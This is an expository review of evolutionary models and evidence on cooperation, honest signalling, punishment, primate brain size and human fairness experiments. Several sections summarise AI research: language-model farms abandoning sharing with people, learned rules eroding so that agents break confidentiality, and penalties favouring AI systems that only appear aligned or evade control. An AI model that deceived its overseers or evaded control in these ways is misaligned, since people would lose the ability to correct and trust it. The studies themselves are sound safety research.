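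In the donation game, giving lowers the first payoff by 1, whatever the partner does. It raises the second by 2, because mutual giving brings 2 points and mutual keeping brings 0. The agent therefore gives if

−(1 − κ) + 2κ > 0

or κ > 1/3. Since selection sets κ equal to σ, agents give when σ is above 1/3, which matches Hamilton's rule.

These preferences can persist if selfish agents meet each other often enough. In a population of givers, a rare selfish agent meets another selfish agent with probability σ and earns 0, and otherwise meets a giver and earns 3. Its average payoff is therefore 3(1 − σ), while the givers earn 2. At σ = 0.5 the selfish agent averages 1.5 and dies out, but at σ = 0.2 it averages 2.4 and spreads.

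The moral agent cares about doing what would work if others did the same. Its utility function does not include its partner's points. Alger and Weibull note that such agents would share money with a passive recipient and contribute more to public goods than self-interest would justify, as people do in laboratory experiments.

The result is limited as a way to predict agents' motives. If the range of possible preferences is wide enough, some other type will always behave exactly as the moral type does and earn the same points, so selection will not remove it. In this game, for example, an agent that simply likes giving does as well as one that reasons about universal rules. The model also takes the matching process as given and assumes that agents know how common each type is and respond optimally.

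### When signals stay truthful

Agents that communicate can also exploit one another by lying. Signals can stay truthful if both sides want the same outcome, if lying does the liar more harm than good, or if listeners can check what they are told. A variant of a game by the biologist John Maynard Smith illustrates each case.

One of two siblings has spare food and would lose 1 point by giving it away. The food is worth 3 points to the other sibling if it is starving and 1 if it is merely hungry. Only that sibling knows which, and it can call for food. Following Hamilton's rule, each sibling counts half of the other's gains and losses as its own. The owner therefore wants to feed a starving sibling (1.5 − 1 = 0.5) but not a hungry one (0.5 − 1 = −0.5). A hungry sibling still wants the food, because it would gain 1 and count only half of the owner's loss, so a false call brings it a net 0.5.

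If the food were worth only 0.4 to a hungry sibling, that sibling would not want it at the other's expense. The siblings' interests would then agree closely enough for calls to be honest even if calling involved no loss to the caller. If their interests conflict, such a loss can keep calls honest. Calling is not worthwhile for a hungry sibling if the loss exceeds 0.5, but a starving one will accept a loss of up to 2.5. Punishing only the liars also keeps calls honest, so honest callers do not always have to bear a loss.

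The same arithmetic shows why checking deters lying. Suppose the owner checks a share v of calls, and a liar who gets caught receives no food and loses future help worth 2 points. The expected payoff from lying is then 0.5(1 − v) − 2v, which is negative if the owner checks more than one call in five (v > 0.2).

Honesty can survive in a population with a fair number of liars, because the owner does well to answer unchecked calls as long as at least half of them are genuine.

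### Punishment can sustain almost any rule

Groups can punish other conduct besides lying. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can sustain a behavior whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose an 11-member group requires everyone to carry a heavy stone all day, and each member loses 2 points by doing so. Each of the other ten members takes 1 point from anyone who refuses. A member who refuses therefore loses 10 points instead of 2, so everyone carries a stone. The calculation would be the same if the rule required members to share food at a loss of 2 points, because it does not include the benefit to the group.

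Group members would rather leave the punishing to others, as at the shared fishing ground. Boyd and Richerson's solution is a moralistic strategy, whose players punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish. Once such players are common, almost nobody breaks the rule, so they rarely have to punish anyone. When they are rare, they have many offenders to punish and do badly. Punishment therefore explains how a norm persists better than it explains how the norm begins.

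Sanctions do not determine which norm a group ends up with. Competition between groups might favour useful norms, since a group that enforces food sharing may outlast one that enforces carrying stones. A training environment with sanctions but no such competition could make a harmful or useless rule as stable as a good one, and reinforcement learning agents have learned to enforce pointless rules.

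### AI agents that refuse to trade

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies enforcement among AI agents with a farming game. Barley farms and hops farms must trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion, and new farms go to those that invest most. Sending beer to people therefore puts a farm at a disadvantage and, unlike food sharing within a group, brings the farms no benefit. Farms can punish selfish partners only by refusing to trade with them.

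A rule such as "trade only with farms that share" isn't enough to protect sharing. Farms that share lose nothing by trading with anyone, and once enough of them do, selfish farms can move in. Adding "trade only with farms that refuse selfish partners" leaves the same problem, because nobody enforces the new rule. Chassang proved that every finite chain of such rules can fail in this way, starting with the last rule added. A rule that refers to itself solves the problem by requiring farms to refuse any partner that lacks the same rule, much as Boyd and Richerson's moralists punish those who do not punish.

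This protects only against rare intruders. If the enforcers send half of their beer to people, selfish farms grow faster than enforcers once they exceed a third of the population. With repeated random mutations, the enforcers' long-run share of the population is at most (1 − s)^(N − 1), where s is the fraction of beer they send and N is the number of farms. For ten farms and s = 0.5, that is about 0.2 percent. To address this, Chassang proposes a pragmatic enforcer, which shares its beer and excludes others only when enough farms do the same.

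Chassang then ran the game with 100 farms whose decisions came from a language model, GPT-6 Luna. Each farm had a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English that its trading partners could read. The model also revised the constitutions after every round. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Total beer sent to people | Trades completed |
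| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that do not share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners without such trading rules | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the last 20 rounds, the share going to people was only about 6 percent under each of the first three constitutions, and it also fell under the pragmatic one. The self-referring rule raised the percentage going to people but did not clearly raise the amount they received, because it prevented so many trades. Farms kept refusing trades even after most of the sharing that enforcement was meant to protect had disappeared.

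The decline probably had causes other than selection. In every round, each farm had a 25 percent chance that the model would rewrite one of the farm's principles from scratch, using only its latest results. This could erase a commitment to people even without competition. The farms could also read one another's constitutions, which makes this a world of visible preferences. Chassang points out that this visibility is a design choice for AI systems, although it may be hard to verify that an agent follows its published principles.

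### How long a learned rule lasts

Chassang's farms faced pressure against sharing from the first round. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, an agent first learns a rule from people, which they call socialisation, and later faces comparable pressure from a task-only setting.

They start with the earlier example of a lineage that grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies choose the task and the rest choose proper conduct. If every successful copy leaves two copies, the 80/20 lineage grows by about 21 percent per generation in the long run. A 50/50 lineage does not grow, and a 95/5 lineage grows by about 5 percent because the occasional generation that rewards conduct nearly wipes it out.

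The best proportion of copies choosing the task is 80 percent, exactly matching the 80 percent reward rate, only if all copies face the same outcome, unsuccessful copies leave no descendants, and the lineage is very large. If the copies face the same outcome in only half of the generations, the best proportion rises to 88 percent, and if they do so in only one generation in ten, it rises to 97 percent. Two environments can therefore reward good conduct equally often and still favour different amounts of it.

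An agent can approach the right mixture by counting. Consider a situation in which people never reward the task, such as a request to share a confidential document. After h experiences with people and n later experiences in the task-only setting, an agent that began with no leaning either way breaks the rule with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

Selection can produce the same formula without any learning. If a population starts with lineages whose fixed tendencies are evenly spread, the survivors' average tendency follows the formula exactly.

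The formula gives two very different measures of how durable socialisation is. By the first measure, undoing socialisation takes as many experiences as creating it, because the agent breaks the rule at least half the time once n reaches h. But the first violation usually comes much sooner. After 100 experiences with people, the chance of a violation is about 1 percent at the first task-only experience and 11 percent at the twelfth. By the twelfth, at least one violation is more likely than not.

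| Experiences with people | Task-only experiences until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Task-only experiences until a first violation is likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Brennan and colleagues prove that the first number grows in proportion to h and the second in proportion to the square root of h. With many copies running at once, the first violation comes even sooner. The result also applies in reverse. An agent that starts with 100 task-only experiences breaks the rule 99 percent of the time when it first meets people, and it needs about 100 experiences with them before it obeys the rule half the time.

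These numbers apply to an agent that remembers everything. If an agent forgets, so that each new experience moves its tendency 10 percent of the way towards the latest outcome, seven task-only experiences are enough to reverse any amount of socialisation. The proof also assumes that the agent recognises the situation when it recurs, sees which action earned the reward, and can't manipulate the people who judge it. The agent has only two options, so it can't ask for clarification.

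Brennan and colleagues gave small neural networks about 139 experiences with people in each of 144 situations, followed by about 21 task-only ones. One network learned to predict which action would earn the reward and kept training on its whole history. At the end, it broke firm rules 12 percent of the time. Similar networks that trained only on the newest experience broke them more than 97 percent of the time after three or four task-only experiences per situation. But the network with the full history was still training on examples from people during the task-only phase, so its lower rate of rule-breaking shows the value of keeping old examples in the training data more than the strength of what it had learned.

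The networks' training goal also mattered. Those that learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing whichever action earned a reward more often, as an individual learner should, rather than towards a mixture like 80/20. The mixture is a prediction about selection among lineages, and ordinary reinforcement learning need not produce it.

Developers could build in a rule instead of letting the agent learn it. A complete prohibition survives any later training, but it can't adapt if it is mistaken. If people reward the forbidden action in 5 percent of encounters, a lineage that never takes it dies out after an average of 20 encounters under the model's all-or-nothing selection. A strong initial leaning against the action, short of a prohibition, delays violations, but if the rule is wrong, the agent also takes longer to learn that.

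### Human support as a source of selection

In the models so far, the environment's rewards stay fixed or change because of outside factors. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) instead models people and AI systems that affect each other's growth. An aligned AI instance spends part of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies of itself. Aligned instances spread only if people direct their support to the instances that helped, because a thriving human population otherwise supports every AI lineage, including those that contributed nothing.

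Suppose people reward aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones by mistake with probability 1 − s. If the reward is B and helping costs c, selection favours full alignment when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. If the reward is three times the cost, as in the donation game, 2s − 1 must be at least 1/3, so people must reward the right instances at least two-thirds of the time.

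Some alignment can survive without regular rewards. Instances of one lineage can all fail at once because they share software and infrastructure. People may choose to restore those that helped them, so helping works like insurance against such failures. If a shared failure happens in 2 percent of AI generations and helping uses 10 percent of an instance's resources, selection favours helping at most 20 percent of the time. Even if people direct their support with perfect accuracy, this share falls to zero once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

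People also have an incentive to stop checking which systems deserve support, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Partial alignment may not be enough for humans to survive, though this conclusion depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that self-directed AI activity harms people more as AI becomes more abundant.

Restricting the systems that people judge to be self-directed can increase alignment, but people make mistakes in judging them. Very strong penalties can then favour systems that only appear aligned or that evade control, because they make deception worthwhile. Even when restrictions produce real alignment, selection gradually removes it after they end, unless people's support still favours the systems that help them.

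## Comparisons between species: social life, foraging and intelligence

Mathematical models show which traits would spread under stated assumptions, and researchers can compare living species to see what selection has produced. Primates suit this purpose because they differ so much. Some forage alone and others live in groups of fifty or more, some eat mostly leaves and others travel far for fruit, and the largest primate brains are almost a thousand times the size of the smallest. If social life makes animals intelligent, species with more demanding social lives should have larger brains or do better on tests. If foraging does, brain size and test scores should vary with what a species eats and how far it travels.

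Species are not independent pieces of evidence. Several kinds of baboon may have large brains and live in large groups only because they inherited both from one ancestor, so researchers use the primate family tree to correct for shared ancestry. Even then, a correlation does not show whether large groups selected for large brains or large brains made large groups possible.

### Rival explanations of intelligence

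The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten popularised one social explanation for intelligence in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. Animals that live in groups compete with the same companions every day for food and mates. Each animal gains by outwitting its companions and seeing through their tricks, so the competition acts as an autocurriculum that runs over generations. If the hypothesis is right, species with larger brains should deceive each other more and shift alliances more often.

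In 1992, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar made the social explanation measurable by comparing the neocortex ratios of 38 primate genera (groups of closely related species). The neocortex is the outer layer of the brain that handles much of an animal's learning and information processing, and the ratio is its size divided by the size of the rest of the brain. The ratio rose with group size but not with the share of fruit in the diet.

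This became the social brain hypothesis, whose emphasis has since shifted from tricking companions to keeping a group together. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, argue that members of a large group compete for food and want to eat, rest and move at different times. The group breaks up unless its members can manage these conflicts.

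The ecological intelligence hypothesis holds that finding food was a harder problem than social life. The anthropologist Katharine Milton compared howler monkeys and spider monkeys, which are about the same size and live in the same forests. Howlers eat many leaves, which are easy to find. Spider monkeys depend on ripe fruit, which is scattered and soon gone, and their brains are about twice as large. The hypothesis predicts that brain size increases with fruit-eating, home range size (the area an animal regularly uses) and the need to extract food from shells or soil. But fruit also supplies more energy than leaves, so fruit-eaters may have larger brains simply because their diet can fuel them.

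Other hypotheses mainly concern humans. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that people occupy a "cognitive niche", and Steven Pinker developed the idea in 2010. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison and speed over many generations, but people who reason about cause and effect can invent a trap or a way of cooking within a lifetime. Pinker argued that know-how, cooperation and language made one another more valuable, since a person can share knowledge without losing it.

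Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in 2011 with the idea of a "cultural niche". They argued that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to live in the Arctic, where European explorers starved in places that Inuit families had long inhabited. Their account predicts that selection favoured faithful copying, even of practices that nobody fully understands, whereas Pinker's predicts that it favoured good reasoning. A readiness to copy is a disposition, and it could spread norms as easily as practical skills.

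Esther Herrmann and colleagues proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis in 2007, which holds that young children have special skills for learning from and communicating with others, rather than better intelligence of every kind. Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart extended the idea to other animals in 2011. An animal that grows up among tolerant adults can learn more useful skills, so it benefits more from being good at learning. Species with more opportunities for social learning should therefore evolve to be better at solving problems alone too.

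### Diet against group size

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) tested the social brain hypothesis on 144 primate species, many more than most earlier studies. With body size taken into account, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but neither group size nor mating system explained the differences in brain size between species.

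DeCasien writes in an essay about the project, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, that it began with a contradiction between two earlier studies. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other in species where several males and several females live together. Both studies presented their results as support for the social brain hypothesis. A hypothesis that fits both results predicts little unless researchers decide in advance what counts as a complex social life.

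Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, checked how stable such findings are by running the same analysis, with the same brain measurements, on two collections of field data, each covering about a hundred species. The table shows which traits had a statistically significant link with brain size after controlling for body size and the other traits.

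| Species included | First collection | Second collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All available | Home range, daytime activity | Home range |
| Only those in both collections | Diet | Home range |

Even with identical species, the result depended on whose field data went into the analysis. Group size clearly predicted brain size only when the analysis was restricted to species in a small set of brain measurements from 1981, which had supplied much of the evidence for the social brain hypothesis. Body size alone accounted for 77 percent of the variation in brain size in one collection and 73 percent in the other. Adding all five social and ecological traits raised these figures by only two or three percentage points.

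Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, questioned the statistical method behind most of this work, which assumes that brains adapt instantly to a new way of life. They analysed 128 species with a method that allows for a delay. Moving to a leaf diet led to relatively smaller brains, and moving to a more complex mating system generally led to larger ones. But larger groups were associated with slightly smaller brains. In their model, doubling group size would shrink the brain by 2.7 percent over the 73 million years their family tree covers, an effect that seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. Group size is therefore a poor substitute for the other components of social complexity.

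The factors linked to brain size also vary between groups of mammals. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found evidence that both diet and social life help explain brain size across 83 primate species. Across 85 carnivore species, home range was the most notable predictor, and social life did not help explain brain size.

### Why the answers change

Shultz and Dunbar argue that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the brain. They collected 44 published analyses and counted how many found a link between each brain measure and each kind of trait.

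| Brain measure | Social traits | Ecological traits | Test performance, innovation and social learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute brain size | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 9 |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Brain size relative to body size | 7 of 15 | Leaf-eating 6 of 7, home range 1 of 5 | 3 of 9 |

In their view, absolute size reflects how much information a brain can process. Relative size, the brain's size compared with the body's, depends heavily on the energy available to grow the brain. Studies of relative size are therefore likely to find an effect of diet, and studies of the neocortex are likely to find an effect of social life. Relative size can also be a bad guide to ability. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the example of capuchin monkeys and gorillas, whose relative brain sizes do not match their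 abilities.

This explanation is only partly convincing. Many of the 44 analyses reused the same brain measurements, and researchers often leave out results that are not significant. Powell and colleagues also made the effect of group size appear by changing which species they included, without changing the brain measure. The choice of species must therefore explain some of the disagreement.

Comparisons across species introduce further error by using a single average group size for each species. Groups of yellow baboons, for example, ranged from 8 to 44 animals within one population.

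Measuring smaller parts of the brain has not settled the question. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024) measured two regions in 31 brains from 16 species. The frontal pole helps people and monkeys judge their own thinking, and a neighbouring region supports working memory. Both were larger in species that travel farther each day, a sign of demanding foraging. Population density, which they used as a sign of demanding social life, had a significant effect on the frontal pole but narrowly missed significance for the working-memory region.

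Bouret and colleagues conclude that social demands matter more for the frontal pole. But the two estimates for population density differ little relative to their margins of error. The volumes of both regions also rise almost exactly with whole-brain volume, and the effects of travel and density disappeared when the analysis included whole-brain size. The study therefore gives more support to a role for both foraging and social life in brain size than to a special role for either region.

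Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, now argues that social life created the need for larger brains and fruit supplied the energy. On this account, brains grew in species that relied on large groups, rather than large bodies, for protection against predators, but they could grow significantly only if the species also ate more fruit. Powell and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that if food mattered only as fuel, diet should predict brain size better than home range does. They found no such pattern.

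### Testing animals instead of measuring brains

Brain size is only an indirect measure of cognitive ability, so some researchers test animals directly. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) gave two tasks to 96 lemurs from six species whose typical group sizes range from 3 to about 16.

In the social task, a lemur could take food from one of two people. One person could see the food and would snatch it away, while the other had their back turned, faced away in profile or wore a blindfold. In the other task, the lemur saw food inside a transparent cylinder and had to reach round to the open end instead of bumping into the front.

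Species that live in larger groups did better at stealing unobserved. Ring-tailed lemurs, which have the largest groups, chose correctly 75 percent of the time, while ruffed lemurs chose correctly 48 percent of the time, which is about chance. Group size did not predict success on the cylinder task, and brain size predicted neither result. This suggests that social life improves particular social skills without making animals more intelligent in general.

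However, the experiment compared only six species, and the lemurs at the research centre mostly lived in groups typical of their species. Lemurs from larger groups may have learned during their own lives to watch who was looking. The experiment cannot separate such learning from the effects of selection over generations.

*The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), a much larger study, gave some support to the foraging explanation. MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on the cylinder task and on a task in which the animal watched food being moved from its usual hiding place to a new one. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of success. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but group size did not predict success.

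Other researchers doubt that these tasks measure self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) praises the size of the data set but argues that the data do not explain how self-control evolved. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, define self-control more narrowly than the general ability to hold back an impulse. Under their definition, self-control requires a choice between two rewards, where the better one has a drawback, such as a wait. Reaching round a cylinder involves no such choice. They also found that common tests of inhibitory control often lack validity and reliability.

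A reanalysis of the same data, *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025), reports that monkeys and apes were the only animals to beat chance when the food moved, although the reanalysis included only a few species from other groups. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these birds matched great apes at holding back a direct reach despite having far smaller brains, which also complicates the link with brain size.

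Even a perfect test of self-control would not reveal an animal's values. A low-ranking monkey needs self-control both to leave food alone while a dominant monkey is watching and to wait until the dominant one looks away before stealing it.

To test the cultural intelligence hypothesis, Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Their 16 tasks tested physical skills, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, and social skills, such as following a gaze or copying a solution. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did better on the social ones, especially copying.

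This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the test favoured the children because the apes had to learn from a human, who gave all the demonstrations and signals. The children had also spent two years among people who taught and talked to them, so the result does not show how much of their advantage was inborn.

In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) later gave the same tasks to three lemur species. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but equally well on the social ones, even though a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. But Fichtel and colleagues left the copying task out of this comparison because no lemur solved it, so the equal scores exclude the skill that most distinguished the children.

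### An energy model of the human brain

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to identify causes of human brain size, not just correlations with it. In their mathematical model, brain tissue uses energy but also provides skills that help an individual obtain energy, and selection favours the growth pattern that leaves the most descendants. The modelled individuals face four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting food with partners, competing with other individuals, and competing alongside their group against other groups.

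González-Forero and Gardner then looked for the mixture of challenges that produces brains and bodies of human size. The best match was 60 percent getting food alone, 30 percent getting food with partners and 10 percent competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the core of the Machiavellian hypothesis, contributed nothing. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. In some simulations with small neural networks, however, cooperation selected for larger networks.

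These percentages describe the mixture that best reproduces modern humans under the model's assumptions, not measurements of ancestral life. The result depends on how skills are assumed to turn into energy, and especially on whether individuals keep benefiting from learning as their skills grow. Human brains evolved in the model only when this benefit continued, which González-Forero and Gardner suggest may reflect culture. Their result thus favours ecology over social competition but is compatible with the cultural niche.

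González-Forero's follow-up, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), modelled how brain size could have tripled over four million years. In the model, selection favoured fertility, not larger brains directly, and brains grew because the two traits were genetically linked through development. The link arose when individuals faced a difficult environment and, apparently, had a culture that accumulated knowledge. If this is right, even a large and useful trait can spread as a by-product of selection for something else, so its usefulness does not prove that selection favoured it.

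### From ability to disposition

Brain size and test scores show what an animal can do. A lemur that knows who is watching could use that knowledge to steal or to avoid a fight. Two comparisons come closer to showing what animals are inclined to do.

The first concerns tactical deception, in which an animal uses an ordinary behaviour in a way that misleads another animal and benefits itself. In one well-known case, a young baboon screamed as if under attack when it saw an adult dig up a root. Its mother chased the adult away, and the youngster ate the root. Byrne and Whiten asked primate researchers for all such observations and published them as a catalogue.

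Byrne and Nadia Corp used the catalogue in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), correcting each species' record for how much researchers had studied it. Species with a larger neocortex deceived more often, while group size and the size of the rest of the brain had no significant effect. The neocortex result supports the Machiavellian hypothesis, but the group size result suggests that having more companions does not by itself make animals deceitful.

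The records are anecdotes, and observers may be quicker to see cunning in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. The young baboon might have learned that screaming near an adult with food tends to bring food, without any idea of what its mother believed. The scream would still be deception, since it misled the mother and benefited the baboon. But the number of such events depends on ability, opportunity and inclination together. It doesn't show whether an animal would keep deceiving once it stopped benefiting, so it provides no evidence that deceitfulness is a value rather than a strategy.

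Shultz and Dunbar's own data support an explanation based on ability. They recorded which of eleven behaviours occur in each of 129 primate species and looked for those that tend to appear together. Deception clustered with alliances and the policing of fights, but also with tool use, innovation and extracting hidden food. General flexibility would explain this pattern better than a specific inclination to deceive.

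Deception may also depend on cooperation. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (2013) models animals that help only those who seem to deserve it. Animals that cheat openly get no help, so cheats benefit from hiding what they have done. The model predicts that species that cooperate in more ways will deceive more, and a comparison based on Byrne and Whiten's catalogue supported this. Conditional cooperation can protect helpers from exploitation, as the donation game showed, but it may also favour animals that deceive well.

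The second comparison concerns helping. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), Burkart and colleagues tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children. An animal could pull a handle that brought food within reach of its companions but not itself. Control trials without food, or with food that nobody could reach, showed whether the animal was only playing with the handle. The best predictor of helping was how much group members other than the mother cared for infants, and brain size was a much poorer predictor. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys whose whole group carries and feeds the young, helped often, whereas chimpanzees rarely did.

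This experiment is the closest that comparisons between species come to a transfer test. The apparatus was artificial, no animal had begged for the food, and the helper got none of it. But the recipients were familiar companions who might return the favour, and the experiment did not test whether the animals would help strangers. Many recipients were also the helper's relatives, so Hamilton's rule could explain part of the result.

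The evidence is also thin because it comes from only 24 groups, with just one or two for most species. Extensive shared care evolved in few primate lineages, so the result depends heavily on marmosets, tamarins and humans. Chimpanzees do help in some other experiments, for example by handing a person an object that is out of reach. The animals had grown up in groups that differed in how much they shared care, and may have learned to help there. Human generosity varies considerably between societies, so belonging to a species that shares infant care cannot by itself determine how much people help.

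Still, helpfulness and intelligence do not seem to depend on the same features of the environment. In Shultz and Dunbar's analysis, shared infant care and related behaviours formed a separate cluster from deception and tool use. Species that showed more of the behaviours in the infant-care cluster tended to have smaller brains in absolute terms, though their neocortex ratio was not significantly lower. Animals that raise young together share an interest in the infants' survival, and they can be very helpful without being especially intelligent.

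## Field and laboratory studies of people

Marmosets and chimpanzees differ in their genes as well as in how they raise infants, so it is hard to say what made one species more helpful. People share most of their biology but grow up under very different social and economic demands. A difference in behavior between two human groups is therefore more likely to be acquired, especially if children are as well equipped to learn from others as the cultural intelligence hypothesis claims.

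Researchers often measure such differences with anonymous games played for real money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Anonymity removes any benefit to the giver's reputation, so generosity in the dictator game must come from something the player brought to the game. The games therefore roughly test whether what people learned elsewhere transfers to a new setting.

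### Markets and fairness in small-scale societies

*Economic behavior in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich et al., 2005) reports the results of ultimatum, dictator and public goods games in 15 small-scale societies. Pure self-interest failed to predict behaviour in any of them, and behaviour varied more between these societies than between the groups in earlier experiments. People were more generous where they took a larger part in markets and where everyday life offered more to gain from cooperation, and these two features explained a substantial part of the variation.

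Individual circumstances did not consistently explain how people played, within or across societies. If people learned fairness from their own trading, the villagers who traded most should have been the most generous. The result fits better with people learning a norm from their community, although individual differences may have been too hard to measure.

A second round of experiments supported the link with markets. According to the review *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, the two rounds covered 24 societies, from Siberia to New Guinea. More market-integrated societies split money more evenly with strangers, whatever their income, education or community size, and even when nobody could punish a low offer. In follow-up work described in another review, *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, one researcher found that exposure to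 markets predicted larger offers, while another found only weak support for the link.

The main confound is that markets are not randomly located. Fair-minded people may move to trading towns, and traders may prefer places where people already treat strangers fairly. Evidence from 57 Ethiopian communities, where customary rights tie people to their land, makes migration a less likely explanation, but markets may still have developed where people were already fair.

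Low offers also don't necessarily mean that people are selfish in general. Henrich (2016) cautions that the games measure how people behave in brief cash dealings, not their generosity to family or loyalty to friends. Someone who gives little to an unknown player may be saving the money for relatives. Markets may therefore teach people how to treat strangers without making them kinder overall.

Building a community from scratch could have the same effect as trade, since it may also require more cooperation. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* (Kohler 2013) compared 234 households in 6 traditional villages and 14 villages that government land reforms had created almost two decades earlier. The resettled villagers showed a stronger preference for fairness overall, though the difference was clear in only one or two of the three resettlement schemes. The families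 who resettled may also have differed from the others before they moved.

### Fishing alone and fishing in crews

In north-eastern Brazil, whether fishermen work alone or in crews depends on where they fish. Fishermen on a lake go out alone in small boats and compete for the best spots and buyers. About 50 kilometres away, the sea is rougher and the fish are heavier, so fishermen need large nets that one person cannot handle and work in crews of two to eight. The two groups have similar schooling and incomes, and the researchers met nobody who had moved from one setting to the other.

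Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013), in *Rise and fall of competitiveness in individualistic and collectivistic societies*, asked 289 of these fishermen to throw a tennis ball into a bucket ten times. Beforehand, each chose to earn either one unit of money per hit, or three units per hit if they beat an unknown opponent and nothing if they lost. Among the lake fishermen, 45.6 percent chose to compete, compared with 27.6 percent of the sea fishermen.

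Beginners on the lake and at sea competed about equally often, but a gap grew with years of work and became statistically significant at about 17 years. Among those who had fished for at least 20 years, 54.4 percent of lake fishers competed, compared with 21.3 percent of sea fishers. If genes or upbringing had caused the difference, it should have been visible in beginners too.

However, the researchers tested each fisherman at one point in time instead of following anyone for 20 years. The veterans belong to an older generation, and people who disliked the work may have quit. At the lake, fishermen who later left or stopped fishing had been about as willing to compete as those who stayed, which counts against quitting as the explanation there.

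The disposition was also narrow. Lake and sea fishermen were about equally willing to enter contests between pairs (36 and 35.8 percent). Women who did not fish were about equally willing to compete alone in lake and sea villages (15 and 14.7 percent), so the disposition apparently did not spread from the fishermen to the rest of the village.

*Ode to the Sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) tested cooperation among 321 participants in the same villages. The games included a trust game, in which one player sent money, the experimenter tripled it, and the recipient decided how much to return. In a coordination game, players chose between a safe payment and a larger one that they received only if their partner took the same risk.

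| Measure | Lake | Sea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Share returned by the recipient | 32.6% | 43.5% |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 27.9% | 39.8% |
| Share contributed to a public good | 35.4% | 41.8% |
| Share donated to an orphanage elsewhere | 38.3% | 45.7% |
| Players who took the risk in the coordination game | 31.9% | 50.0% |

The donations suggest that crew work affects more than how people treat their crewmates. Sea fishermen were no more willing than lake fishermen to take risks in a separate lottery, so risk tolerance does not explain their trust. Women who did not fish again showed no clear difference, donating 27 percent by the lake and 24.1 percent by the sea, although only 54 women took part.

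About a quarter of the lake participants were women, compared with fewer than 2 percent at sea, and gender was related to cooperation. After adjusting for gender, age, education and income, the sea fishermen's lead on a combined index of cooperation fell from about 8 percentage points to 6. The evidence on departures is also weak, because Gneezy and colleagues could trace who had left in seven of the eight lake villages but only one of the three sea villages. The case for an effect of work is stronger for competitiveness than for cooperation, because they could not establish how cooperation changes with the amount of teamwork.

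### Threats, rice and strict norms

Scarcity and danger may affect how strictly people enforce norms, whatever those norms require. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand and colleagues, 2011) compared 33 nations. Tight cultures have many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, while loose cultures have weak norms and more tolerance. Scientific American reports that the researchers asked almost 7,000 people questions such as whether others in their country would strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour. The tight countries included Singapore, Japan and Pakistan, and the loose ones included New Zealand, the Netherlands and the United States.

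Nations tended to have tighter norms if they had faced more threats, such as resource scarcity, high population density, disease, natural hazards and conflict over territory. A group in danger may benefit more from coordinated behaviour. But this is a correlation across only 33 countries, and neighbouring countries are not independent data points because they share religions and histories. Tight countries also tend to be more autocratic, and a government that punishes dissent could produce strict norms without any ecological threat.

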